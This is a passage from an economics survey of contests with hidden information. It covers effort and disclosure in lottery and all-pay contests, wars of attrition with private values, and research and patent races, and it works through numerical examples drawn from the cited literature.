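Revealing abilities only when both players are strong produces the most total effort for any mix of types. Two strong players who know about each other compete at full intensity. A strong player who is told nothing can infer that its rival is weak, but a weak player never learns whom it faces. In the 50% case, the weak player therefore still exerts effort of 0.224, instead of the 0.188 it would exert if it knew its rival was strong, and its strong rival exerts more effort in response. Two weak players exert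 slightly less effort than they would if they knew they were equal, but this loss is smaller than the gains.

This policy depends on the organiser committing to it in advance. If the organiser can decide what to reveal after seeing the players' abilities, Serena finds that efforts are the same as under full disclosure. The better choice between full disclosure and full secrecy also reverses if the organiser wants to minimise effort or to maximise the chance that a strong player wins. In the table, total effort differs by less than 3% between full disclosure and full secrecy.

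### Unknown costs and unknown values

This report has so far treated a low cost of effort and a high value for the prize as interchangeable. Wasser shows that this is valid when comparing private with public information, but not in comparisons with the no-information case.

When costs are unknown, the lottery contest produces the least total effort under no information, provided that players have the same average cost. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1 or 2, total effort is 33.3 with no information and 35.4 with private or public information. Effort in a lottery contest between equals is inversely proportional to cost, so a player who learns that its cost is low raises its effort by more than a player who learns that its cost is high reduces it.

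The ranking reverses when values are unknown. With values of 1 or 3, two players who know only the average of 2 spend 1.0 in total, versus 0.875 when each knows its own value. Wasser proves that the same ranking holds in any two-player lottery contest where the players' average values are equal. A player's effort equals its value times the average product of its chances of winning and losing. That product is never more than 1/4, so an informed player never spends more than a quarter of its value, while two players who know only the average value each spend exactly a quarter of it.

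Effort and spending can also move in opposite directions. In the example with unknown costs, when players learn their own costs, they exert more effort but their spending falls from 50 to 47.2, because low-cost players contribute a larger share of the effort. An organiser who wants output and contestants who want to save money would both prefer that players know their own costs.

Wasser finds no general rule for whether private or public information leads to more total effort. The table shows each player's average effort for a prize of 1 when unit costs are equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

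| Players | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2500 | 0.2622 | 0.2616 |
| 3 | 0.2222 | 0.2383 | 0.2297 |
| 10 | 0.0900 | 0.1100 | 0.1068 |

Total effort is higher here under private information, but only by about 0.2% with two players. It is higher under public information if low costs are sufficiently more common than high ones, which matches Serena's result. Public information also produces more total effort among ten players if everyone starts with a fixed effort of 0.1 (0.0311 versus 0.0291).

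The all-pay contest has a firm ranking of private and public information, but when costs are unknown, no information can rank first or last. For a prize of 1, the standard formulas give these totals:

| Equally likely unit costs | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| 1 or 10 | 0.182 | 0.325 | 0.303 |

When the cost of effort differs widely between players, those who don't know their own cost must plan for the average, which is mostly determined by the high cost. Players with a low cost therefore plan as if their cost were higher than it is.

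In *The Value of Information in Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*, Seel (2013) studied an all-pay contest in which one player doesn't know the size of its rival's head start. The results differ in kind from those for unknown costs or values, so the rankings above don't automatically apply when a head start is unknown.

### Suppression and empowerment as a common explanation

Sorokin and Matros try to explain these conflicting results by asking whether a leader's effort makes the laggard's next unit of effort less effective (suppression) or more effective (empowerment). Hiring can have either effect. Large football clubs buy the players that small clubs develop, so a small club gets less from its own scouting. A dominant technology firm may instead train newcomers to the industry, whom smaller rivals then hire away.

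Their main theorem is that a wider spread of privately known costs around the same average lowers effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. Without either kind of feedback, the spread does not affect effort.

This happens because of how the rival's effort y enters the earlier formula for a player's best effort. When costs are more spread out, so are the rival's efforts, which raises the average of y² even if the average of y stays the same. Every type of player then gains less from effort and cuts back under suppression, but gains more and works harder under empowerment.

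The same reasoning applies when an organiser can send each player a signal about that player's own cost. A more informative signal spreads out the players' estimates of their costs, and average effort depends only on the mean and variance of those estimates. To get the most effort, the organiser should therefore tell players nothing under suppression and everything under empowerment, and a partly informative signal never produces more effort than this.

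An example shows the size of these effects. In the earlier formula, let b and c both be 1, and let each player's cost be 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. Total effort is then:

| Feedback | Players know only the average cost | Each knows its own cost | Both know both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression (a = 1) | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.555 |
| None (a = 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Empowerment (a = −1) | 0.449 | 0.458 | 0.458 |

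The first two columns of totals follow the theorem. Sorokin and Matros don't analyse the last column, which comes from applying the same formula when costs are public. Under suppression, telling players their own costs lowers total effort, but telling them their rivals' costs as well recovers about a quarter of the loss. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether not knowing a rival's strength raises or lowers effort.

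The rule does not cover every suppressive contest, even for information about a player's own ability. Wasser proved that players in a lottery contest exert the least effort when they don't know their own costs, whereas under the rule they would exert the most, because the lottery contest always involves suppression. The results are compatible because the contest success functions differ. In Sorokin and Matros's formula, effort falls linearly with cost, so averaging over costs has no effect of its own. In a lottery contest between equal players, effort is inversely proportional to cost, and the extra effort from low-cost players outweighs the loss from suppression. The rule does match the two-player lottery and all-pay results when values, rather than costs, are unknown.

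The results apply directly only where the model doesn't need to cap its winning probabilities, as in the example, where they stay between about 0.3 and 0.7. If suppression is strong enough, high-cost players stop competing altogether, and the simple formula for average effort no longer holds. Players in the model also choose once, at the same time, so it can compare different kinds of contest but can't describe a race in which the lead changes hands.

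Uncertainty about costs plausibly raises effort in industries where laggards learn from leaders, but so far this prediction depends on one special formula.

### Partial disclosure and voluntary entry

An organiser can also reveal part of what it knows. Zhang and Zhou (2016), in *Information Disclosure in Contests*, studied a lottery contest in which one player's value is public and the other's is private. If the private value has just two possible levels, the organiser can do no better than reveal it fully or not at all.

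Whether disclosure or secrecy produces more total effort depends on the strength of the player whose value is known. In the working version of their paper, Zhang and Zhou show that full disclosure is best when the known value is above the square root of the product of the two possible hidden values, and secrecy is best when it is below. If the hidden value is 4 or 9, the threshold is 6. A known player with value 5 would be discouraged by learning that its rival's value is 9, so secrecy keeps it competing. The probabilities of the two hidden values don't affect the result, unlike in Serena's contest, where both players have private information.

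With three or more possible values, partial disclosure can be best. For some strengths of the known player, the organiser should reveal the other player's value exactly if it is low, but if it is one of the top two, say only that. For all-pay contests, *Information Design in Simultaneous All-Pay Auction Contests* (Kuang, Zhao and Zheng, 2018) shows that the best public message depends on how closely the two players' values are correlated.

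These results assume that the players have already entered. Serena conjectures that hiding abilities would discourage weak players from entering a lottery contest, which might raise total effort. In the example with values of 1 and 3, secrecy makes entry less attractive to weak players only when strong players are common. If 80% of players are strong, secrecy lowers a weak player's expected net gain from 0.100 to 0.084. If 20% are strong, secrecy raises it slightly, from 0.213 to 0.215.

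In an all-pay contest, a policy of revealing values after entry may not affect who enters. A player with a given value expects the same net gain whether values will be private or public, at least if entrants have the same prospects and learn how many rivals they face.

The number of entrants may also be secret. Chen, Jiang and Knyazev (2016), in *On Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Stochastic Entry*, found that an organiser should hide the number if each extra unit of effort is harder to exert than the last, and announce it if each is easier. They apply this rule to several cases of voluntary entry, but it fails when some players are more likely to enter than others.

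## Wars of attrition against a rival of unknown staying power

In the contests described so far, each player chooses its effort once. Many rivalries instead continue until somebody gives up, as when two firms lose money in a market that can support only one. Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition, and the player who holds out longest wins. The fight ends when the loser quits, so the winner has to endure only as long as the loser does, whereas the winner of an all-pay contest expends all the effort it chose. Each side also learns about its rival by waiting, because a rival that has lasted a long time is probably strong.

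### The waiting game with known values

Maynard Smith's *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) used this game to study disputes that animals settle by display, without physical contact. Two animals want a prize worth v to each, and each loses 1 per unit of time spent waiting.

No fixed waiting time is stable. If every animal waits for the same time, one that waits slightly longer always wins. If that common time is more than v/2, an animal that quits at once also does better than the rest, whose average payoff is negative.

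In the stable solution, quitting times are random. Suppose a rival that is still present quits at a constant rate r. Waiting another short interval dt costs dt and wins the prize with probability r · dt. A player is indifferent between staying and quitting only if r · v = 1, so each must quit at the rate 1/v. On average, the fight then lasts v/2 and the two players together spend v, the whole value of the prize.

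Because the rate of quitting is constant, a rival that has already waited an hour is no more likely to quit in the next minute than it was at the start. Maynard Smith also predicted that animals would display at a constant intensity, since one that showed it was about to quit would encourage its rival to outwait it. Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish fits both predictions fairly well. Contests varied greatly in length, and eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end.

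### The stopping rule when values are private

Myatt's *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005) credits Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith (1978) with an early version of the war of attrition in which each player knows only its own value for the prize. Let F(v) be the probability that a player's value is below v, and f(v) the density at v. We look for a plan b(v) that both players follow, in which players with higher values wait longer.

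Suppose both players are still present at the moment when a player with value x would quit. The rival's value must then be above x. If a player stays until everyone with a value up to x + dx has quit, its rival leaves in that interval with probability f(x) · dx / (1 − F(x)). The extra waiting costs b′(x) · dx. A player with value v should stop when x reaches v, so the gain and the cost must be equal at that point:

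b′(v) = v · f(v) / (1 − F(v))

The player with the lowest value quits at once. Adding up the slope from there gives the stopping rule:

b(v) = the integral of t · f(t) / (1 − F(t)) from the lowest value up to v

Before x reaches v, waiting gains the player more than it costs, and afterwards it gains less, so no other stopping time is better. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the integral is

b(v) = −v − ln(1 − v)

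| Player's value | Longest time it will wait | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.809 | 0.320 |
| 0.9 | 1.403 | 0.405 |
| 0.99 | 3.615 | 0.490 |

A player who values the prize at 0.9 is willing to pay up to 1.403 for it. This is rational because the player cannot recover what it has already spent, so it only has to decide whether staying in for another moment is worth the added cost. It rarely pays the full amount, since most rivals quit much earlier.

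Average payments equal the efforts of v²/2 in the all-pay contest with the same values, so total spending averages 1/3 in both. If a player's value rises slightly and its plan stays the same, its expected gain rises by the increase times its chance of winning. Adjusting the plan adds almost nothing, because it was already the best one. Chances of winning therefore determine how the expected gain grows with value. In both contests the player with the higher value wins and a player with value 0 gains nothing, so expected gains are the same, and so are average payments.

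Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, show that total spending in the two contests is no longer equal when one player's high value makes a high value for the other more likely. Players then spend more in the war of attrition, provided that the link between their values is not too strong. In an all-pay contest a player's spending depends only on its own plan, but in a war of attrition it also depends on how long the rival lasts, and a player with a high value now tends to meet a persistent rival. In one of their examples, where the correlation between values is only about 0.05, total spending is 0.390 in the war of attrition and 0.380 in the all-pay contest.

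### What a rival's persistence reveals

When players' values are private, each moment a rival stays in the contest rules out the lowest values it could still have had. The table tracks a player with value 0.8 in the example with evenly spread values.

| Time elapsed | Lowest value a rival can still have | Average value of such a rival | Rate at which it quits | Player's chance of winning from here |
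|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.193 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 60% |
| 0.504 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 33% |
| 0.809 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0% |

A player with value 0.8 starts with an 80% chance of winning. The rival's quitting rate is always 1 divided by the lowest value the rival could still have, so the rate falls as that value rises. Staying is worthwhile for this player only while the rate is above 1/0.8 = 1.25.

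*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) applies this reasoning to two firms in a market, each of which knows its own costs but not its rival's and decides only when to leave. Suppose a firm loses $1 million a month while both remain and would gain $50 million from having the market to itself. It should stay as long as it thinks the rival has more than a 2% chance of leaving in the next month. The longer the rival stays, the less likely it is to have high costs, so the firm lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival will leave. When that estimate reaches 2%, the firm leaves, even if its own finances have not changed.

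### Too many equilibria

In the waiting game, unlike the all-pay contest, either player may quit at once in equilibrium, even when both know who is stronger. Suppose it is public that one player values the prize at 3 and the other at 1. The weaker player should quit at once if it expects the stronger one to stay forever, but the stronger player should also quit at once if it expects the weaker one to stay forever. Both outcomes are equilibria. In each, the player who threatens to stay never has to carry out the threat, because the other quits immediately.

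Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, found that such one-sided equilibria always exist, and that under some conditions there is also a continuum of equilibria with random quitting. When players are unequal, random quitting oddly favors the weaker one. Each must quit at a rate that keeps the other indifferent, so the player with value 3 quits at rate 1 and the player with value 1 quits at rate 1/3, and the weaker player wins 75% of the time.

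Maynard Smith showed that animals can settle a contest by any visible difference between them, even if it has no bearing on strength. If later arrivals always retreat from earlier ones, no animal gains by breaking the custom, and none wastes time fighting.

Private information does not remove this problem. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) describes a continuum of equilibria in which two players with identical prospects behave differently. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) gives the formulas for evenly spread values. In one of these equilibria, a player with value 0.5 waits 0.288 in the aggressive role and 0.118 in the passive one, compared with 0.193 when both players follow the same rule. More lopsided customs reduce total spending, which falls from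 0.333 to 0.201 if the aggressive player with value 0.5 waits as long as a passive player with value 0.91. The stopping rule derived above therefore predicts behaviour only when no custom favours one of the players.

### How a rival that might never quit settles the matter

Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson proposed a way to choose among the equilibria when players know each other's values in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"* (1989). They gave each player some chance of following a fixed "irrational" strategy and showed that this can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player concedes immediately.

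In the simplest case, there is a small chance that a player never quits. Suppose the players with values 3 and 1 each have a 1% chance of being this type. An ordinary player has no reason to wait past the time by which any ordinary rival would have quit, because a rival who remains will never quit. The latest time at which an ordinary player would quit must therefore be the same on both sides.

At the quitting rates above, the chance that the stronger player is still present falls to 1% after 4.6 units of time. The weaker player quits more slowly, so the same fall would take 13.8 units. The two times can match only if the weaker player quits at the very start with probability 95%. This probability is 99% if the chance of a never-quitter is 0.1%. The stronger player benefits because the weaker one has less to gain from waiting and so takes less time to be convinced that its rival may never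 leave.

The same device works with private values. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, explain that without never-quitters the waiting times of players near the top of the range grow without limit, which leaves the match between the two sides' plans there undetermined. A small chance of a never-quitter gives both plans the same finite endpoint, from which one can work backwards to a single equilibrium. When the two sides have identical prospects, this is the symmetric equilibrium with the stopping rule above. Myatt obtains a single equilibrium whether or not values have an upper limit, but Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero conclude that the device works only with a limit.

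Myatt then finds that when the two sides have different prospects, the side with the weaker reputation almost always quits at once, even if it actually values the prize more. The result depends on which side is much more likely to value the prize very highly, because only such a player would find it worthwhile to carry out a threat to stay for a very long time.

This result holds only in the limit, as the chance that a player never quits approaches zero, and that chance must be extremely small for the result to be a good approximation. In one of Myatt's examples, the stronger side's values are spread evenly up to 1 and the weaker side's up to 0.8. A weaker-side player with value 0.5 has the higher value half the time. Under Myatt's formula, that player wins 37% of the time if the chance of a never-quitter is 1%, 25% if it is 0.1%, and still 6% if it is one in a million. In real disputes,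 the chance of a stubborn rival is rarely so small, so a bad reputation should shorten the fight and lower the odds of winning, but it need not decide the outcome.

Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. A player whose value for the prize might be extreme is more dangerous to outwait than one whose value is known to be moderate, even if the moderate value is slightly above the first player's average. Players therefore have a reason to keep their rivals uncertain.

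### More than two players

Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, studied contests with several prizes. If five firms are in a market that can support two, and a firm pays nothing more once it leaves, the two firms that value a place least drop out at once, even though each firm knows only its own value. The remaining three fight over the two places. While four or more firms remain, a firm about to leave would pay to wait a moment longer but could not win by doing so, because even if another firm left, there would still be too many.

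The result changes when firms keep paying after they give up, for example when every firm in an industry loses sales until it settles on a common technical standard. Giving up then saves a firm money only by ending the contest sooner. Klemperer and Bulow found that the time at which each firm gives up does not depend on the number of surplus firms or on what the other firms do.

Both results assume that the firms have identical prospects. Myatt points out that if some firms look weaker from the start, all three surplus firms in the market example could leave immediately.

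### When uncertainty shortens the fight and when it prolongs it

With evenly spread values, total spending depends on what the players know and, when values are public, on which equilibrium they play:

| What the players know | Average total spending |
|---|---|
| Only that the prize is worth 1/2 on average | 0.500 |
| Their own values | 0.333 |
| Both values, with random quitting | 0.409 |
| Both values, with the weaker player quitting at once | 0 |

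As in the all-pay contest, players who don't know their own values spend more, so the fight lasts longer. Better information moves the two players' estimates of their values further apart, so the one with the lower estimate quits sooner on average. Sorokin and Winter prove a related result for confrontations in which every moment also risks a disaster. If both sides learn more about their own stakes, the chance that one concedes before a disaster rises, in one example from 80% to 87%. Higher stakes reduce that chance. In the same example, it falls from 87% to 81% if high values become more common and the average rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

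Not knowing the rival's value can lengthen or shorten the fight, depending on which equilibrium the players would follow if values were known. Hiding values causes a fight that would not otherwise happen if the weaker player would have conceded at once, but shortens the fight if the players would have quit at random times. The never-quitter argument supports immediate concession, so ignorance more plausibly prolongs the fight when rivals are clearly unequal.

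When only one side learns more about its own stake, the effect depends on where the two sides start. Sorokin and Winter find that when the sides start as equals, a small improvement in one side's information helps about half as much as the same improvement for both. But if one side's estimate of its stake is almost certain to be close to 1/2, and the other side knows its own stake exactly, the first side gives way so early that disaster is almost impossible. If the first side then learns slightly more, it sometimes has a reason to hold out, and disaster becomes more likely.

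Myatt's argument doesn't explain why long fights between unequal sides happen. He suggests that the early stages of a real fight may produce direct evidence of who is stronger. The side that looks weaker would then have a reason to stay for a while, in case it turns out to be the stronger one.

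## Research races in which rivals cannot see each other's progress

Rivals in a research race make progress as well as wait, unlike those in a war of attrition, so one of them can be ahead. How hard each works may depend on whether it can see the gap.

### How a visible lead makes the follower quit

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) compares a patent race to a running race in which running hurts more at higher speeds. A runner who starts well behind may decide that effort is futile, so the leader can finish at an easy pace.

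Harris and Vickers (1985) modelled this idea in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*. Two players take turns to advance towards a finishing line, and each can always see where the other is. Suppose advancing d steps in one turn costs d² and each player values the prize at 100. A player within 10 steps of the line can then finish in one turn without spending more than the prize is worth.

In a race where the leader is 9 steps from the finish line and the follower is 12, finishing in one turn would cost the follower 144. If the follower only moves closer, the leader can finish on the next turn. The follower therefore quits, and the leader can take several small, cheap steps instead of one expensive one.

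A player can also be "ahead" in this sense while further from the finish line. For example, a player that values the prize at 400 can afford to cover 20 steps in one turn. If it is 18 steps away, a rival that values the prize at 100 will quit even if the rival is only 12 steps away. Harris and Vickers conclude that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects its behaviour, if at all, only in the first stage of the race.

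This result is weaker when effort makes progress more likely but does not guarantee it. In Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader still works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. In a related model, Vickers finds that effort drops markedly once one player leads, although neither stops completely.

A very small visible lead can end a race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied two firms whose chance of a discovery grows with their experience. The patent is worth pursuing for a firm on its own, but both firms would lose money if they stayed until the end. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other drops out at once, even though it might have won by luck.

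The firm with more experience is the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against an active rival. From then on it will never leave, so the follower would have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to start unless it has some way of taking the lead.

### Catching up unseen

A delay in seeing the rival's work gives the follower a way to catch up. In the last of their three models, Fudenberg and colleagues let each firm advance by zero, one or two steps per period, with two steps costing more than twice as much as one. Each firm knows its rival's position at the start of the period but not how many steps the rival is taking during it.

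Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10 and two steps cost 30. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both reach the finish line in the same period, the one that has gone further wins. If they are tied, each has an even chance of winning.

If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower would sprint, at a cost of 30, for a tie worth 50. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, and then the leader would do better by taking only one step. In equilibrium, therefore, both choose at random. The leader sprints 40% of the time, which makes the follower's expected gain from sprinting zero. The follower also sprints 40% of the time and otherwise quits.

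The follower wins only 12% of these races, but because it might compete, total spending averages 30, compared with 10 if it were certain to quit. A follower that is two or more steps behind quits, because it cannot draw level before the leader sees its progress and responds. The largest gap that a follower can hope to close unseen shrinks as the delay gets shorter. As the delay approaches zero, any lead ends the race, as it does when progress is visible.

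Weyant and Yao (2005), in *Strategic R&D Investment Under Uncertainty in Information Technology*, reach a similar conclusion about delays by another route. Their firms can start, pause and resume research at any time. If each quickly sees what the other is doing, both can hold back, because a firm that broke the truce would soon face retaliation. They then invest even later than a single firm would. If the delay is long, each fears being beaten and invests early. Slow information thus raises effort in both models, in one because followers stay in the race and in the other because restraint is harder to enforce. (Late sight of a rival's decision to stop raises further problems, which a later section takes up.)

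### A race in two stages

A firm that can't see its rival's progress can still learn something about it from how much time has passed. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) analyse firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Their example is a vaccine, which a company could develop with established viral-vector methods or, after more research, with messenger RNA. Each firm has fixed resources to divide between the two routes, and the first to finish the product wins.

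Suppose developing the product takes 2.5 years on average with the old method. Discovering the new method takes 1 year on average, and developing the product with it takes another year on average. Success is equally likely at every moment of work on a given task, regardless of past effort on it.

When discoveries are visible, both firms start by looking for the new method. Each wins half the time, whereas a firm that chose the old method while its rival looked for the new one would win 49% of the time.

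Once one firm makes the discovery, the other has two options:

- It can keep researching. It has a 50% chance of making its own discovery before the rival finishes, and then a 50% chance of finishing first, so it wins 25% of the time.
- It can switch to the old method. It succeeds at a rate of 0.4 per year against the rival's 1, so it wins 0.4/1.4 of the time, or 29%.

It therefore gives up the route that is faster on average (2 years versus 2.5) for the one more likely to succeed before the rival does. Kim and Poggi call this the fall-back strategy.

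If discoveries are hidden, neither firm knows when to fall back. After t years in which the rival has only researched and no product has appeared, the chance that it has the new method is

t / (1 + t)

The longer a rival has had to make the discovery, the more likely it is to have made it. But a rival that had made the discovery might well have finished by now, so the absence of a product makes it less likely that the rival has the discovery. After four months, a researching firm has a 28% chance of having made the discovery, or 25% given that no product has appeared.

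At that point in the example, each firm without the new method moves five sixths of its resources to the old one and leaves one sixth on research. The two forces then cancel out, so the belief stays at 25%. The rival's chance of finishing is now 0.5 per year. Against this rival, either route wins 44% of the time, so the firm has no reason to shift its resources again.

The product takes 1.21 years on average when discoveries are visible and 1.24 years when they are hidden. If the first firm to make the discovery shared it, the average would be 1 year. So in this example, not sharing a discovery delays the product by 0.21 years, and hiding it adds only another 0.03. Because resources are fixed, secrecy changes what the firms work on but not how hard they work. A firm that can't see its rival's discovery may spend months looking for something the rival has already found.

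### Deciding when to claim the prize

These races end when a competitor reaches a fixed goal. In many real races, a competitor also decides when its work is good enough to patent or publish. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model two firms whose inventions become more valuable through improvements that arrive at random. Each firm keeps its improvements secret until it files for a patent, which ends the race. A firm that waits may get a better patent, but its rival may file first.

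In equilibrium, a firm files once the value of its invention passes a threshold, and the threshold falls over time. The firm knows only that its rival hasn't filed. Early on, the rival is unlikely to file soon because it has had little time to improve its invention. Later, the rival is more likely to have an invention just short of the threshold, so its next improvement could end the race.

An example shows how far the threshold can fall. Suppose improvements arrive once a year on average and each adds 1 on average to an invention's value, with small improvements more common than large ones. Research has no running cost, firms discount the future at 25% a year, and the loser gets nothing. A firm without a rival would file once the value reached 4, when the yearly loss from delay (25% of 4) equals the expected yearly improvement.

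With a rival, the threshold in Hopenhayn and Squintani's formulas starts at about 3.6 and falls towards 0.8. In the long run, each firm expects its rival to file after one more improvement, and improvements arrive about once a year. A firm that waits therefore risks losing the invention's whole value at that rate, in addition to the 25% lost to delay. At a value of 0.8, these two expected losses together equal the expected improvement of 1.

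When the firms can see each other's inventions, the race ends sooner. Each would like to file just before the other, so both become willing to file at lower and lower values. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that the race must end by the time the two values add up to twice the long-run threshold, or 1.6 in the example. An invention worth 2 in the first week would therefore end a visible race, while in a hidden one its owner would keep improving it.

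Secrecy thus slows the publication of inventions but gives firms time to improve them. It can also benefit the firms. If the loser's payoff doesn't depend on the quality of the winner's invention, two firms that shared their profits would wait even longer than two secretive rivals, so secrecy brings the rivals' timing closer to what is best for them jointly. Stronger patents don't always speed up filing, because they raise the value of both the current invention and future improvements.

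A firm may also not know whether it has a rival. In *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012), each competitor enters at a secret time and reveals itself only by making the move that ends the game. Here too, firms tend to lose less profit by rushing when information is private.

These findings run opposite to those of the information-lag model of Fudenberg and colleagues because the firms are deciding different things. In that model, a follower chooses whether to continue, and secrecy keeps it working. Here, both firms are still working and choose when to stop improving, so secrecy reduces the pressure to file early. Both effects could occur in a single industry, with more firms in the race and each filing later.

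### Bad gambles by players who see only their own position

Some competitors can choose how much risk to take. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models players whose positions move up and down at random, like the value of an investment. Each player sees only their own position and decides when to stop. A player whose position reaches zero is bankrupt and has to stop. The player with the highest final position wins, and the only drawback to continuing is the risk of losing ground.

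Suppose two players both start at 100 and their positions are as likely to rise as to fall. Both stopping immediately can't be an equilibrium, because if one player did so, the other could continue until it reached either 101 or zero, and would reach 101 first 99% of the time.

*Gambling in contests with random initial law* (Feng and Hobson, 2016) restates the solution, in which each player's final position is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. Against such a rival, every extra point adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so a fair gamble leaves that chance unchanged. A quarter of players still finish with less than half of what they started with.

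Players also gamble when the odds are against them. The table assumes that a position typically swings by about 100 in a year and also trends downward. The figures come from the same condition, that no further gamble can improve a player's chance of winning.

| Downward trend per year | Average final position | Highest final position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 183 |
| 100 | 91.4 | 131 |
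| 500 | 96.9 | 107 |

The published version of *Gambling in contests* (2013) reports that, for any number of players, expected losses are greatest when the trend is moderately bad. Players gamble for a long time but lose little on average when the trend is only mildly bad, and they stop soon when it is severe.

Secrecy only partly explains why players take risks. A player that could see it was behind would also gamble, since second place is worth nothing. But when positions are hidden, a player that is comfortably ahead doesn't know it and may keep taking risks it doesn't need.

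### When the goal may be out of reach

In the models so far, someone always succeeds eventually. If the goal might be impossible, a rival's failure or departure is evidence about whether it can be reached.

Suppose a goal has a 50% chance of being reachable. If it is, each firm working on it succeeds at an average rate of once a year. After a year without success, a firm that knows only its own results puts the chance that the goal is reachable at 27%. If it also knows that an equally active rival has failed, it puts the chance at 12%, so firms that can see their rivals' failures give up sooner.

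A rival's departure can matter even more. Suppose a goal has a 30% chance of being reachable, and each of two firms runs a private test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. After the test, continuing costs each firm 35, and the prize is 100. If the goal is reachable, a firm that continues alone wins the prize, and if both continue, each has an equal chance of winning.

A firm whose test failed puts the chance at about 10%, so it quits. A firm whose test succeeded faces one of two situations:

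| Rival | Chance that the goal is reachable | Expected prize | Best choice if the firm can see its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 87% | 43.6 | Stay |
| Quits | 30% | 30 | Quit |

The firm would rather compete with a confident rival than have the race to itself, because the rival's departure reveals a failed test. If departures are hidden, the firm averages over the two cases and expects a prize of 37.9, so it stays whether or not its rival has left. Hiding departures therefore raises effort in this example, and the extra effort goes into projects that the firm would have abandoned if it had known its rival had left.

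Private knowledge can also reduce effort. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a model by Moscarini and Squintani of a winner-takes-all race in which each firm has private information about how quickly the invention is likely to arrive. The firms spend less on research than they would as a team, provided the team is impatient enough.

Firms may also be able to choose how much to learn before they commit. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, two players can pay for information before taking a risky step that rewards whoever moves first, and neither sees the other's research or actions. More research by one player can lead the other to do more or less, depending on what both initially believed.

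Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, ask whether policy should make firms reveal their signals about a risky project. If the firms are alike and only the first to invest gains, competition eliminates all the profit and disclosure does not affect welfare. If one firm's signals are more public than the other's, welfare is highest when that difference is largest. A rule promoting disclosure by all firms may therefore do harm.

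### When an organiser should report progress

The organiser of a contest can often decide what contestants learn about each other, and the best choice depends on how it awards the prize. Return to the goal with a 50% chance of being reachable, and let the prize be 100 and the cost of research 20 per year for each of two firms. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) study contests for experimentation of this kind. Solving the example for three sets of rules gives:

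| Rules | Each unsuccessful firm gives up after | Chance of success if the goal is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the first success, which takes the whole prize | 0.69 years | 75% |
| Hide successes until the end; the first takes the whole prize | 0.58 years | 69% |
| Hide successes until the end; all who succeed share equally | 0.92 years | 84% |

Under the first rule, a firm quits when its chance of success in the next year is no longer worth 20. It knows that its rival has failed too, which makes it pessimistic. If successes are hidden, the firm no longer knows this, but when the first success wins the whole prize, it also has to consider that its rival may already have won. The second effect is stronger, so the firm quits earlier.

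Sharing the prize removes most of the worry, because a late success still earns at least half. The firm therefore continues longer than under either of the other rules. The drawback is that one firm may keep looking for something the other has already found. An organiser that pays for the research itself might therefore prefer to announce successes.

Reports can also steer contestants towards the same method. Lemus and Temnyalov (2021), in *Diversification and Information in Contests*, study an organiser that can publish evidence about which of several technologies looks best. Their examples include data-science competitions, where the organiser decides how much data to release. In equilibrium, contestants divide their effort among the technologies in proportion to the chance that each is the right one. Publishing evidence therefore concentrates effort on the technology that looks best, but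 leaves less effort on the alternatives if the evidence is misleading.

Suppose one of two technologies works, and a test can shift the odds from 50:50 to 70:30. Let x units of effort on the right technology succeed with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ. With two contestants and a prize of 4, total effort is 2, and publishing the test result raises the chance of success from 63% to 66%. With a prize of 20, total effort is 10, and publishing lowers the chance from 99.3% to 98.4%. With the larger prize, both technologies already get plenty of effort, so moving effort to the more promising one adds less to the chance of success than reducing effort on the other takes away. Lemus and Temnyalov find more generally that an organiser should reveal less when the prize is larger or there are more contestants, and more when its evidence is very reliable.

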